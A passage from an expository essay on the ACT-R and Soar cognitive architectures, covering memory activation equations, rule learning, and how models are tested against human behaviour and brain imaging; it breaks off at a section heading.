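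Suppose an office worker has looked up or recalled Lena's phone extension three times, 100 seconds ago, 10 seconds ago and 1 second ago. The three uses contribute 0.1, 0.316 and 1, which add up to 1.416. *B*, the natural logarithm of this sum, is about 0.35. Sixty seconds later, if the worker has not thought of the number again, the uses are 160, 70 and 61 seconds old and contribute 0.079, 0.120 and 0.128, so *B* has fallen to about −1.12.

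The most recent use loses 87% of its contribution in that minute, but the oldest loses only 21%. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then slows down, with *B* falling by only another 0.28 over the following minute. Practice raises *B* because each use adds a term to the sum, so a fact with many old uses can remain available for a long time.

### From activation to recall

ACT-R adds random noise to the activation at each attempt, and a retrieval succeeds only if the result is above a threshold. The probability of success is

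*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^((*τ* − *A*)/*s*))

where *A* is the fact's activation before the noise, *τ* is the threshold and *s* sets the amount of noise. A fact exactly at the threshold has an even chance. The time a retrieval takes is

*T* = *F* × *e*^(−*A*)

where *F* is a scaling factor in seconds. For the office worker, let *τ* be −1, *s* be 0.4 and *F* be 0.35 seconds, and suppose that nothing in the situation serves as a reminder, so that *A* equals *B*. At the start, the chance of recalling the extension is about 97% and the retrieval takes 0.25 seconds. A minute later the chance is 43% and the formula gives 1.07 seconds.

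That last figure is the retrieval time at the fact's average activation, which is slightly below the threshold of −1. Recall succeeds only when noise raises the activation above the threshold, so a successful retrieval takes less than 0.95 seconds. A failed attempt takes 0.95 seconds, the same time as retrieving a fact exactly at the threshold.

The more freely a modeller can choose these numbers, the less they predict. The decay rate and the noise stay within a narrow range across models, but the threshold and *F* vary a great deal. *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory* (Brasoveanu, 2015) mentions two models of sentence comprehension that use values of 0.14 and 0.46 for *F*. Anderson and colleagues report that *F* tends to be about 0.35 × *e*^*τ*, so that a retrieval at the threshold takes roughly 0.35 seconds. That would make *F* 0.13 in the example, and the two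 retrievals would take 0.09 and 0.39 seconds. The absolute times therefore depend on the choice of *F*, but the later retrieval always takes about 4.3 times as long as the earlier one, because *F* cancels out of the ratio.

### What the situation adds

The current goal also raises the activation of related facts:

*A* = *B* + Σ *W* × (*S* − ln(fan))

The sum runs over the items in the goal that also appear in the fact. *W* is the attention each item receives, normally 1 divided by the number of items in the goal. The fan is the number of facts in which an item appears, and *S* is a constant, often about 2. The more facts an item appears in, the less it helps to retrieve any one of them. This part of the equation reflects the finding that people are slower to recognize a fact about a person when they have learned many others about that person.

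Suppose a colleague now asks for Lena's extension, which puts "Lena" and "extension" into the office worker's goal. Each gets half the attention. If the worker knows two facts about Lena, her name has a strength of 2 − ln 2, or 1.31. If the worker knows seven extensions, the word "extension" has a strength of only 0.05. Together they add 0.68 to the activation, nearly all of it from the name.

| | Activation | Chance of recall | Retrieval time |
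|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, no reminder | 0.35 | 97% | 0.25 s |
| One minute later, no reminder | −1.12 | 43% | 1.07 s |
| One minute later, after the question | −0.44 | 80% | 0.54 s |

With *S* at 2, the formula gives a negative strength to any item that appears in eight or more facts, so a relevant question would make the answer harder to recall than no question at all. A modeller has to set *S* high enough to prevent this, and the right value depends on how many facts the model stores. This matters little in a laboratory task with a few dozen facts, but it would be a problem for an agent that keeps learning.

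ACT-R can also retrieve a chunk that only partly matches the request, but it lowers the chunk's activation for each mismatch. Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson illustrate this in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R* with a game in which people run a sugar factory. Each day the player chooses a workforce from 1 to 9, aiming to keep output at 9 tons. The output is twice the workforce minus the previous day's output, give or take one ton. Players get better at the game but cannot explain how output depends on the workforce.

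The model also works without the formula. It stores each day as a chunk, then looks for a past day that began like today and ended with the desired output. If yesterday's output was 7 tons, the model might retrieve a day that followed an output of 6, on which a workforce of 8 produced 9 tons. The match is close enough, so the model chooses a workforce of 8 again. People hit the target 8 times in the first 40 days and 15 times in the next 40, and the model hit it 9 and 14 times. The model's skill here consists of examples good enough to act on, which is one reason Taatgen and colleagues say that useful knowledge, rather than true knowledge, is fundamental in ACT-R.

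### Why forgetting takes this form

Anderson tried to derive the base-level equation from the job that memory has to do, rather than simply fitting it to data on forgetting. He called this approach rational analysis. A person has too many memories to keep them all equally available. If *p* is the probability that a memory is needed now, *G* the gain from retrieving it and *C* the cost of considering it, an efficient system would start with the memories most likely to be needed and stop when *pG* falls below *C*. It would therefore have to estimate *p*, and the obvious evidence is how the memory has been used in the past.

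In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler set out to measure how past use predicts future need. They could not record every demand on people's memories, so they used three substitutes: two years of *New York Times* headlines, recordings of what people said to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's own email. A word in a headline requires the reader to recall what it refers to, and a message requires the recipient to recall something about the sender. For each word or sender, Anderson and Schooler looked at a stretch of 100 days, or 100 utterances, and checked whether that word or sender appeared again in the next day or utterance.

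Past frequency was a simple predictor of whether an item would appear again. A word that had been in the headlines on half of the last 100 days had about a 50% chance of being there the next day. For speech and email, the chance was slightly lower than the past proportion because new words and senders kept appearing.

The odds that a word or sender would reappear fell as a power of the time since its last appearance, with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email. In the headlines, each doubling of the gap cut the odds by about 40%. An exponential curve, in which the odds fall by the same proportion every day, did not fit. Human forgetting shows the same pattern. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. The effort he saved fell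 roughly as a power of the delay.

ACT-R's equation follows from these results if we assume that each past use of a memory adds *t*^−*d* to the odds that the agent needs it now. The total odds are the sum of these terms, and *B* is the logarithm of that sum. Activation is thus an estimate of the log odds that the memory will be useful.

The derivation supports the general shape of the equation better than its details. Ebbinghaus's exponent was only 0.126, far from those found in the environment. Anderson and Schooler argue that only the form of the curves has to agree, because the step from need to measured performance can change the exponent. Modellers settled on the standard decay rate of 0.5 because it worked in many applications, not because they derived it from environmental data. When Anderson and Schooler looked only at items that had appeared exactly twice, the exponents ranged from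 0.20 to 1.03, depending on the source and the gap between the two appearances.

There is some doubt about whether forgetting follows a power function. *One Hundred Years of Forgetting* (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996) fitted 105 mathematical functions to 210 published memory data sets. The power function was among the four that fitted best, but the four were hard to tell apart from the data. Much larger collections of Twitter and Reddit posts later showed regularities similar to those in the headlines, but existing mathematical models of memory did not predict the details well. A new model that also accounted for the span of time over which an item had appeared did better.

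The standard equation cannot explain why people remember material longer if they space out their study sessions. The environment has a similar pattern. After a long absence, a word whose two earlier appearances were far apart is more likely to return than one whose appearances were close together. But the equation has a fixed decay rate, so moving the first use further into the past can only reduce activation. Anderson and Schooler's model therefore gave each use its own decay rate. In a later version, a new use decays faster if the memory is still highly active at the time, so cramming has a smaller lasting effect than spaced study. *Reliable detection and continuous monitoring of memory dysfunction in mild cognitive impairment* applies this version to older people. The model includes a "speed of forgetting" that the researchers estimate for each patient.

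Anderson and Schooler believe that memory takes its form from the environment, though they acknowledge that someone could still think the match between the two is accidental. I would treat this as no more than a belief, because three samples of text from the 1980s can show that forgetting is well suited to some modern demands, but not how it came to be so.

### Learning which rule to use

Often several rules match the buffers at once. ACT-R then fires the one with the highest utility, again after adding noise. In the version of 2004, the utility was *PG* − *C*, where *P* was the estimated probability that the rule would lead to the goal, *G* the value of the goal and *C* the expected cost in time. *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of course notes, gives the simpler update that replaced it:

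*U* ← *U* + *a* × (*R* − *Δt* − *U*)

*R* is a reward, *Δt* is the time between the rule's firing and the reward, and *a* is the learning rate. ACT-R applies the update to every rule that has fired since the last reward. If a rule with a utility of 0 fires two seconds before a reward of 10, and *a* is 0.2, its utility rises to 1.6. If the same thing happens again, the utility rises to 2.88, and with enough repetition it approaches 8. A rule that fires five seconds before the same reward approaches only 5, so models come to select the quicker of two successful methods more often.

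Taatgen and colleagues illustrate this kind of competition with a puzzle in which people build a stick of a given length from three others. To make 101 from sticks of 155, 22 and 10, a person can start with the long stick and take away two of 22 and one of 10. Starting with a short stick and adding more narrowly misses the target. The model has one rule for starting each strategy, and experience raises the utility of the rule that tends to work. Noise makes the model occasionally try the other rule, which helps if the puzzles change.

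The same noise keeps a model from always making the best choice. In a guessing task where one of two buttons lights up 90% of the time, Anderson and colleagues calculate that the older version of ACT-R would eventually choose that button on about 86% of trials. Choosing it every time would win more often, but people also tend to choose each button about as often as it lights up. Such human data do not show which learning rule is right, however, and according to the course notes, there is no strong theory or evidence for any particular scheme.

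### How two rules become one

ACT-R acquires new rules through production compilation, which merges two rules that fire in succession. Suppose a person has learned to answer "7" to the word "vanilla". At first this takes two rules. One reads the word and requests the number that goes with it, and the other types whatever number memory returns. Compilation produces a single rule:

> If the task is to recall the number for a word, and the word is "vanilla", then type 7.

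The fact is now part of the rule, so the model no longer has to retrieve it. The model answers faster, and it can answer even if the fact has dropped below the threshold. But the new rule works for only one word.

Compilation cannot merge two rules if the second depends on information the first requests from the outside world. For example, a rule that looks at a word and a rule that responds to that word must remain separate. If they were merged, Anderson and colleagues point out, the model would hallucinate the word instead of reading it.

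A new rule takes over only after the model has created it repeatedly. In the 2004 version, the new rule's estimated probability of success starts at zero. Each time the model creates the rule again, the estimate closes 5% of the remaining gap to the estimate for the first of the two original rules, so it takes about fourteen repetitions to get halfway. The current version also starts new rules with a low utility and raises it when the model relearns them. The model continues to use the old pair until the new rule takes over, so practice speeds it up gradually.

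Compilation also lets ACT-R learn a task from instructions. Anderson and colleagues stored the instructions for a simplified naval radar game in declarative memory and gave the model general rules for following any such instructions. At first the model pressed the key that saved its work 1.738 seconds after the previous key. It spent 0.37 seconds trying and failing to remember where "save" was on the menu, then had to look for the word, read it and repeatedly retrieve its next instruction. By the end of practice, rules connected the command directly to the key, and the interval was 0.300 seconds. This is a plausible account of how people go from following written steps slowly to performing them without thinking. But the researchers had rewritten the instructions in a restricted format, and they assumed that the model never forgot them.

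### ACT-R and Soar compared

Laird thinks ACT-R's small working memory is perhaps its most fundamental difference from Soar. In the tower problem, the Soar agent compared the scores of three possible moves. An ACT-R model could work out the same scores, but it would have to store some of them while it calculated the others. A score stored once, ten seconds earlier, has a base-level activation of −1.15. With the settings from the phone example and no reminder, the model would fail to recall it about six times in ten.

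Laird notes that builders of ACT-R agents for practical use often get round this limit by adding task-specific buffers, for instance to hold intermediate results in language processing. This makes the agents more capable, but the limit on working memory then constrains their behaviour less and so explains less of it. The small working memory does mean that the rules only have to match a handful of chunks, so ACT-R avoids the extra computation that Soar needs for matching as its working memory fills up.

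In ACT-R, a step of thought is one rule, which contains both the conditions for an action and the action itself. Soar spreads the same knowledge over several rules and can learn each separately, so an agent can learn a new reason to reject a move without learning anything new about how to make it. ACT-R can learn that a rule rarely helps, but it has no equivalent of Soar's preferences.

The two architectures also differ in how they store what they learn:

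| | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| What a new rule combines | Two rules that fire in succession | All the reasoning in a substate that led to a result |
| When the new rule takes effect | After the model has relearned it repeatedly | Immediately |
| How facts enter long-term memory | Automatically, when a rule clears a buffer | Deliberately, through an operator |
| Memory for past experiences | No separate store | Automatic snapshots in episodic memory |
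| How far activation spreads | To directly connected facts | Through several levels if the programmer allows it |

Soar's immediate learning suits an agent that should not have to solve the same problem twice, but people do not seem to acquire skills this way. When Laird's group tried to model human skill learning closely, they had to modify Soar to use a rule only after learning it several times.

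The architectures differ most in how they support an agent's reasoning about its own reasoning. Soar responds to an impasse by opening a substate, where the agent can work on the problem of what to do next. ACT-R has no such mechanism. It signals a failed retrieval from declarative memory in a buffer, so a rule can respond to it, but it does not signal that no rule matched or that the choice between several was close. A modeller has to foresee such situations and write rules for them, and a model without a suitable rule stops.

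An ACT-R model does have some indirect access to its own state. For example, it can measure how long a retrieval took and treat a slow one as a sign that the fact is poorly learned. Laird describes such self-monitoring as relatively unexplored in ACT-R. He suggests that a designer could combine Soar's operators with a limited working memory and add one buffer that describes the current impasse. This would allow at least one level of reasoning about reasoning. It is an open question whether one level would be enough for the complex planning that Soar agents do, or whether people have a similar limit.

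## Tests against human speed, errors and learning

ACT-R's equations give every retrieval a duration and a chance of failure, so researchers can run a model through the same experiment as people and compare their response times and errors. Comparing only scores is much less informative, because two programs may both recognize every sentence they have studied even if one relies on decaying memories and the other looks the sentences up in a list. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check which sentences take longer, what mistakes occur under time pressure, how performance improves with practice, and how a second task affects it.

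### More facts, slower recognition

In a fan experiment, people study sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" and later have to recognize them. A word's fan is the number of studied sentences it appears in, and recognition slows as the fan grows. In 1985 Peter Pirolli and John Anderson had people practise the same sentences for ten days. Each person and place mentioned in the sentences appeared in either one sentence or three.

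Anderson and colleagues later applied ACT-R's activation equation to the recognition times. They gave "hippie", "in" and "park" a third of the attention each and kept the usual decay rate of 0.5. Under these assumptions, retrieval time is proportional to

(fan of "hippie" × fan of "park")^(1/3) / √*n*

where *n* is the number of times the learner has practised the sentence. If the hippie and the park each appear in three sentences, retrieval should take 9^(1/3), or 2.08, times as long as if each appears in only one. Practising four times as much should halve the retrieval time.

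The researchers fitted only two numbers to the data, a time of 597 milliseconds for reading the sentence and pressing a key, and a factor of 890 milliseconds that converts activation into time. The predicted and measured times correlated at .986. The two fitted numbers cannot improve this correlation, because they only stretch and shift the predictions. Both numbers were close to the values from another fan study.

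The ratios also imply that the hardest sentences should need a little over four times as much practice to reach the speed at which the easiest ones started, and people did eventually pass that point. The gap between easy and hard sentences narrowed with practice but was still substantial on the tenth day, as expected if practice shortens all retrievals by the same proportion.

The correlation makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. People sped up quickly at first and then more slowly, and almost any theory with a learning curve of that shape would correlate well with their times. The size of the fan effect is a stricter test, though its existence is not, because the equation already included the fan to account for earlier experiments of this kind. The model also assumes that reading and pressing the key take as long on the tenth day as on the first, although people probably get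 faster at both.

### Which word puzzles people fail

Soar researchers have mostly built agents, but Laird points to two detailed models of human behaviour in Soar. One of them relies on the activation mechanism that Soar adopted from ACT-R. In *Modeling the Remote Associates Test as Retrievals from Semantic Memory*, Schatz, Jones and Laird (2022) studied puzzles that give three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and ask for a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case "cheese". In an earlier study with 144 of these puzzles, people solved an average of 33 when given 7 seconds for each and 44 when given 15. Most people recognize the answer once they hear it, so the difficulty seems to be retrieving it.

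The Soar model works as follows:

1. It retrieves the three given words, and activation spreads from them to associated words in proportion to the strength of each link.
2. It retrieves the most active word and checks whether that word has a link to all three.
3. If not, it excludes the word and tries again.
4. After a set number of attempts, it guesses the retrieved word with links to the most given words.

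With "dew", "comb" and "bee", one version first retrieved "mountain", which gets a lot of activation from "dew" and none from the other two words. It then retrieved "hair", "brush" and "sting" before reaching "honey", which gets a little activation from all three words.

Schatz and colleagues tried five databases of associations. Two came from word pairs in written English and three from people who had named the first word that came to mind. To measure how closely the model matched people, they sorted the puzzles into 12 groups by difficulty and compared the number of correct answers in each group. R² is the share of the variation between groups that a straight-line relation between people's scores and the model's accounts for. The table gives the 15-second results from before the researchers added noise to the activation.

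| Source of the associations | Links | Puzzles solved | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus of Contemporary American English | 852,217 | 41.0 | 0.68 |
| Google Books | 72.8 million | 17.0 | 0.65 |
| Human Brain Cloud, an online game | 2.4 million | 46.4 | 0.88 |
| University of South Florida norms | 70,699 | 27.7 | 0.78 |
| Small World of Words | 460,938 | 48.6 | 0.91 |
| People in the experiment | | 44.3 | |

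With moderate noise and six attempts, the Small World of Words version solved 42.0 puzzles and reached an R² of 0.98. For the 7-second condition, it solved 31.5 puzzles with the same noise and four attempts, while people solved 32.9, and the R² was 0.90.

A model's score alone does not show how closely it matches people. When Schatz and colleagues made all the links in the Small World of Words equally strong, the model solved 54.9 puzzles instead of 48.6, but its fit to human data (R²) fell from 0.91 to 0.68. Strong associations with the wrong words get in people's way, and making the links equal removed this interference from the model.

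The R² of 0.98 describes 12 group averages, so a model can solve the wrong puzzles within a group without lowering it. Schatz and colleagues do not report how well the model predicts the difficulty of individual puzzles. Three earlier models by other researchers had correlations with human difficulty of 0.41 to 0.74. In the version that solved 48.6 puzzles, 19.6 of the correct answers were guesses, and the human data do not show how often people guessed.

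Some of the model's fit to human results comes from the word associations rather than from Soar's memory. Schatz and colleagues also made predictions from the databases alone, assuming that people solve a puzzle exactly when links lead from all three given words to the answer. For the 7-second condition, the Human Brain Cloud links alone gave an R² of 0.84, and running the model without noise gave 0.83, though the model came closer to the number of puzzles people solved. With the Small World of Words, the model also raised R² from 0.65 to 0.97, so the retrieval process mattered much more there.

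The model tests errors but not speed. It leaves out reading and typing, and the researchers chose the number of attempts that best fitted each time limit instead of calculating how many a person could make. It also tests very little that is specific to Soar, because the puzzles involve no look-ahead in substates and no chunking. A good match therefore supports the theory of memory that Soar shares with ACT-R.

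### Dialling at the wheel

Two tasks can also interfere with each other. ACT-R had already reproduced people's times for responding to a tone and a position together, but the model was built after that experiment. In 2002 Dario Salvucci and Kristen Macuga used ACT-R to predict, before testing anyone, how dialling a mobile phone would affect driving.

Salvucci already had an ACT-R model of a driver that looks at a point on the road near the car and another further away, corrects the steering, and looks again. He and Macuga modeled four ways to dial a phone and combined each with the driver model. None of these models contained a rule about distraction. But ACT-R has only one visual module and fires one rule at a time, so the combined model cannot check the road while it looks for a key on the phone, and the car drifts until the next correction.

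The combined model predicted that the dialling methods that required the most looking would disturb driving the most, even if other methods took longer. The prediction is useful because a designer might otherwise concentrate on making dialling quicker. Salvucci and Macuga then ran an experiment in a driving simulator, and the results confirmed several of the model's predictions.

This is good evidence for ACT-R's limits on doing two things at once, since the interference came from combining two models and not from an extra number that the researchers could adjust. However, they did have to choose the points in dialling at which the model would return to the road, and the car drifts further the longer the model stays away. Salvucci and Niels Taatgen later proposed a general mechanism for switching between tasks in ACT-R, so that modellers would not have to make this choice separately for each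 pair of tasks.

### Learning a fast video game

Anderson and colleagues (2019) modeled how people learn a fast skill from the beginning, which is harder than modeling a driver who already knows how to drive. They used games based on Space Fortress, in which a player steers a ship through frictionless space and fires missiles at a fortress. The model starts with the instructions in declarative memory and gradually compiles them into rules, as in the radar game. But the instructions do not specify how long to hold a key or when to fire, so the researchers added a module called the Controller, which learns these values from feedback. A single model with the same parameter settings simulated how people learned three games.

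Gianferrara, Betts and Anderson (2021), in *Cognitive & motor skill transfer across speeds*, then tested a similar model on a new game. A ship circles a balloon, and the player must keep turning the ship to aim at it. Each hit inflates the balloon by a tenth, and once it is full, two quick shots burst it. If the player fires too soon after the last shot before then, the balloon pops and the player has to start over. If the player waits too long, it deflates. The right interval between shots is 0.5 to 1.2 seconds at high speed. At low speed, everything takes twice as long.

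The Controller starts with a wide range of intervals and estimates the payoff *V* of each. It chooses an interval with a probability proportional to

*e*^(*V*/*T*), where *T* = 1 / (1 + *t*/180)

and *t* is the time in seconds. *T* controls how much the model explores. Suppose one interval has a payoff 0.5 higher than another. At the start, *T* is 1 and the model is about 1.6 times as likely to choose the better interval. After five three-minute games, *T* is 1/6 and the model is about 20 times as likely to choose it. Old results also gradually lose their influence, a form of forgetting that Seow, Betts and Anderson (2021), in *A Decay-Based Account of Learning and Adaptation in Complex Skills*, examined as an explanation of how people adapt when a familiar task changes.

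Eighty people played 15 games each. Half of them switched speed after the fifth game and switched back after the tenth. The researchers compared the players with versions of the model that differed only in how they handled the switch. One kept a single record of the right interval and had to unlearn it. Another started a second record for the new speed and returned to the first when the old speed came back.

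Unlike people, the version with one record did much worse right after each switch. Its average scores typically differed from people's by 479 points, compared with 304 for the version with two records. With two records, the error in the number of premature shots per game also fell from 11.6 to 4.7. A third version, which also began exploring widely again after the switch, fitted slightly worse, with an error of 312 points. People therefore seem to keep separate timings for the two speeds and to rely on their earlier experience rather than start their search afresh.

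The model missed the human averages by 304 points, only about as much as two groups of twenty people differed from each other. Those two groups played exactly the same high-speed game for the first five rounds, and their median scores were 1,844 and 2,128.

Gianferrara and colleagues also measured how much of the skill carried over when players switched to a new speed. A value of 100% means that players who switched did as well as those who had practised at the new speed from the start.

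| | People | Model with two records |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the slow game | 76% | 82% |
| Switching to the fast game | 131% | 68% |

The model's result clearly does not match the human one in the fast game, though the researchers attribute the human figure partly to poor learning in the group that played only at high speed. The model also fired too early for a while after a switch, because it could learn the new timing only from feedback. People did not make this error, perhaps because they could see how fast everything was moving. The model pressed the keys more regularly than most people, resembling the better players. All its runs started with the same settings, so it does not explain why some people learn faster than others.

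Part of the mismatch may come from the model's use of the same internal clock for all intervals. Gianferrara, Betts and Anderson's *Time-related Effects of Speed on Motor Skill Acquisition* found signs that people time actions differently depending on whether the interval is shorter or longer than a second.

Later work has extended the model to less restricted learning. In *Discovering skill*, Anderson, Betts and colleagues (2021) had it learn a game by exploring instead of following instructions. The model looks for sudden changes in the game and associates them with preceding events. The researchers argue that discovery and instruction can produce identical skills if both lead to an understanding of what causes what.

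Another extension concerns teamwork. *A Study on Teamwork in a Dynamic Task* (Dimov, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) paired players in a version of Space Fortress where one ship has to draw fire so that the other can attack from behind. The players could not communicate, but in 9 of 14 pairs one player made at least two thirds of the kills. *An Integrated Model of Collaborative Skill Acquisition* (Dimov, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) combined the Controller with anticipation and the adoption of roles. The researchers had already seen people settle into roles, so the model explains this behaviour but did not predict it.

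### Skills that carry over to other tasks

In the balloon game, only the speed changed. A theory of learning should also predict how much learning one task helps with a different one. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that skill transfers between two tasks to the extent that they share identical elements. Mark Singley and Anderson later took these elements to be production rules. Someone who has learned one text editor should therefore learn another faster if some of the same rules apply.

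This account has trouble explaining transfer between tasks that are done in similar ways but have no complete rules in common. A rule for one editor, for example, may include commands that another editor lacks. Dimov and colleagues acknowledge that ACT-R did not fully account for the amount of transfer in some experiments. To address this, Taatgen modified the architecture in 2013, dividing rules into much smaller steps, such as perceiving an object, recalling a fact or pressing a key. Learning combines steps that often occur together, and other tasks can then reuse the combinations even if the facts involved are completely different.

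PROPS, which Bryan Stearns completed in 2021, is the other detailed model of human behaviour that Laird mentions. It brings Taatgen's theory to Soar, using chunking to combine the small steps into larger rules. To match people's gradual improvement, it needs the modified version of Soar that delays the use of new rules.

PROPS shows that Taatgen's idea does not depend on the details of ACT-R. It is weaker evidence for Soar as a theory of the mind, because the modification replaces one of Soar's assumptions about learning. The classic experiments on text editing date from the 1980s, so a model built decades later can explain their results only after the fact.

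### How easy is a good fit?

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a close match between a model and data is not much evidence for the model by itself. A reader also needs to know what results the model could not have matched, and how firmly the data rule those results out. If the model could have fitted any plausible outcome, fitting the actual one does not support it.

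The objection is especially serious for architectures because modellers choose the rules as well as the parameter values. If an ACT-R model responds 50 milliseconds too quickly, the modeller can correct it by adding one more rule. Gonzalez (2012) notes that modellers also have considerable freedom to choose parameters and mechanisms when fitting ACT-R to human data. Her own approach uses one generic set of rules and relies mostly on stored examples of past decisions for learning, so the modeller has fewer opportunities to write a strategy that happens to match the data.

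Keeping the parameters the same across tasks also limits the freedom. This works well for the fan experiment, where the decay rate and the division of attention came from earlier research and the two fitted numbers could not affect the correlation. It helps the video game model only partly. The parameters stayed the same for three games, but each game needs its own instructions, and the researchers later added forgetting to the Controller. It helps the word puzzle model least, because Schatz and colleagues chose the database, the noise and the number of attempts by looking at the fit. They did report how much these choices mattered. With the two best databases, R² stayed between 0.83 and 0.98 at every noise level they tried, as long as they adjusted the number of attempts. The result is therefore fairly robust, but the data cannot determine how noisy human memory is.

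If a prediction is made before the data are available, the model can't be adjusted to fit them. The driving study meets this standard best, although it mainly predicted which dialling methods would be worst, which is easier than predicting exact amounts of drift. In the balloon game, the researchers correctly expected people to adjust their timing and become more consistent. The model also made errors, firing too early after a change of speed and putting transfer to the fast game at 68%, which show that it could not fit every possible result. By contrast, the word puzzle data had been available since 2003, and the fan data were almost twenty years old when Anderson and colleagues fitted them in 2004.

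The evidence is weakest when researchers compare a model with its rivals. The balloon game study compared three versions of ACT-R, so it gives good reason to prefer two timing records to one, but not to prefer ACT-R to a different theory. For the word puzzles, Schatz and colleagues tested word2vec and GloVe, two systems that learn word meanings from text, and neither ever gave a correct answer as its first choice. But both were already old and simple by 2022 and, unlike the Soar model, could not check whether a word fitted all three clues. Bourgin and colleagues (2014) found that a quite different model, a random search that moves from word to word, also matched people's patterns of responses on this kind of puzzle. Good fits from such different models suggest that the data do not yet show which account of the search is correct. Centaur, a language model trained further on human choices,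 is a much stronger rival than any of these.

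## Tests against brain imaging

Two models can produce the same keystrokes at the same times but differ in the steps between them. Response times cannot distinguish such models, but brain scans might. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in the activity of nearby brain cells by several seconds. ACT-R's developers have assigned its main modules to small regions of the brain, so since 2003 ACT-R models have automatically predicted what a scanner should record during a task.

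### From busy modules to a predicted signal

The assignment makes a limited claim. A region must become active whenever its module is busy, but other regions may become active too. Borst, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), in *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition*, describe the procedure:

1. The researcher runs the model on the task and records when each module is busy. The record is 1 while the module is working and 0 otherwise.
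2. Each moment of work produces a delayed rise and fall in blood oxygen, whose typical shape is known from other research.
3. Adding up all these responses gives the predicted signal for the module's region.
4. The researcher compares the prediction with the signal from that region, scan by scan.

Anderson and colleagues write the response to a single moment of activity as *B*(*t*) = *t*^*a* × *e*^(−*t*). The predicted signal at time *t* is then

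*M* × ∫ *i*(*x*) × *B*((*t* − *x*)/*s*) d*x*

where the integral runs from 0 to *t* and *i*(*x*) is the record of ones and zeros. *M* sets the height of the signal, *s* stretches it in time and *a* determines its shape. The peak comes *a* × *s* seconds after a brief burst of activity. For memory retrieval the researchers' values were 4.17 and 1.47, which puts the peak about 6 seconds after the retrieval.

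They fitted these three numbers separately for each region, so a good match to the shape of one curve is weak evidence for the model. But some predictions do not depend on these numbers. If a module is busy for twice as long in one condition as in another, the area under its curve should be twice as large, regardless of the blood flow in that region.

### Algebra in the scanner

In one study that Anderson and colleagues report, eight people spent five days learning to solve equations in an invented notation. They worked out each answer in their heads, which took zero, one or two transformations, and then pressed five keys. The researchers scanned them on the first and last days.

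In the ACT-R model, the imaginal module takes 200 milliseconds for each change to the mental picture of the equation. Retrieving a fact takes 650 milliseconds on the first day and 334 on the fifth, because practice raises activation. The total time each module is busy, in seconds, follows from the number of steps:

| | No transformation | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginal module, both days | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
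| Retrieval, first day | 0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Retrieval, fifth day | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The scans showed this pattern. In the parietal region assigned to the imaginal module, the signal rose even for the easiest problems, rose more for harder ones and changed little with practice. In the prefrontal region assigned to retrieval, the signal did not rise for the easiest problems, and for the others it was smaller by the fifth day. In the motor region, the signal had the same shape every time but came later when the answer took longer.

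None of the three sets of predictions deviated significantly from the data, although a test with eight people could easily miss a moderate error. Practice reduced the signal in one region and left the other almost unchanged. This contrast is better evidence, because no choice of blood-flow parameters could have produced it.

Activity in a fourth region, the basal ganglia, did not match the model's prediction. ACT-R assigns production rules to this group of structures deep in the brain. Rules fire at a roughly constant rate, even between problems, so the signal there should have stayed level, but it rose on the first day and not on the fifth. Anderson and colleagues suspected that the rise reflected the learning of new rules, but they had no theory of why learning would increase the signal. They had also proposed that all neural processing passes through the basal ganglia, but conceded that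 this is "simply false", since areas of the cortex also connect directly to each other.

### A model that fitted behaviour and failed in the scanner

Borst and colleagues tested ACT-R on two further data sets. In the first, people solved another kind of invented algebra, in which the pair 4 and 3 stands for 4 + 3 + 2. The researchers adjusted the activation of addition facts to match the response times of 18 people, then predicted their scans.

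The second test was much harder. Nineteen people kept a cursor on a moving dot, counted high tones, or decided whether each letter matched the one two places before it, doing either one task or two at once. This time the researchers used a published model without adjusting anything. The table gives R² between the predicted and recorded signals, using ACT-R's original regions.

| Module | Brain region | Algebra | Multitasking |
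|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginal | Intraparietal sulcus | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Declarative memory | Inferior frontal sulcus | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Right hand | Precentral gyrus | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Vision | Fusiform gyrus | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Hearing | Superior temporal gyrus | | 0.43 |

The multitasking model had predicted the main patterns in people's errors and response times. In the model, counting tones and comparing letters interfere with each other because both tasks use the imaginal module, which holds only one chunk. The model therefore had to keep moving the count and the letter in and out of declarative memory, so the brain regions associated with the imaginal module and declarative memory should both have been especially active. But activity in the imaginal region fell when people combined the two tasks, and counting tones alone hardly seemed to involve it. People may have repeated the count to themselves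 instead.

So brain scans can refute a model that fits people's behaviour, which is the best argument for using them. The failure is stronger evidence against this model of the task than against ACT-R itself, because a modeller could write different rules that do the counting by silent speech. This freedom to choose the rules also makes the successes weaker evidence for ACT-R, as it does with response times.

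### Does each module have its own region?

ACT-R's developers originally chose the regions from the research literature and adjusted them slightly with experience. Borst and Anderson later searched for the modules without assuming these regions. Using data from five earlier experiments with ACT-R models, they looked for places in the brain where the signal rose and fell with each module's activity. For hearing, hand movements, declarative memory and the imaginal module, they found regions close to the original ones.

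The exception was vision, for which the search led to a region further back in the brain. In the multitasking experiment, this new region responded to tracking the dot, while the old one responded more to the letters. Borst and colleagues concluded that ACT-R lacks a module for spatial reasoning and should have one.

The search also showed that modules share brain regions. Activity around the inferior frontal gyrus followed both declarative memory and the imaginal module, so the researchers had to find the places where one explained the signal better than the other. More activity in the "retrieval" region therefore does not prove that someone is retrieving a fact. Defenders of the mapping can reply that a model has to match several regions at once, over time and across conditions, and that a wrong model is unlikely to do so by chance. The multitasking failure gives this reply some support.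 Borst and colleagues add that researchers must not use the same model both to locate a module and to confirm the prediction.

### The Connectome test

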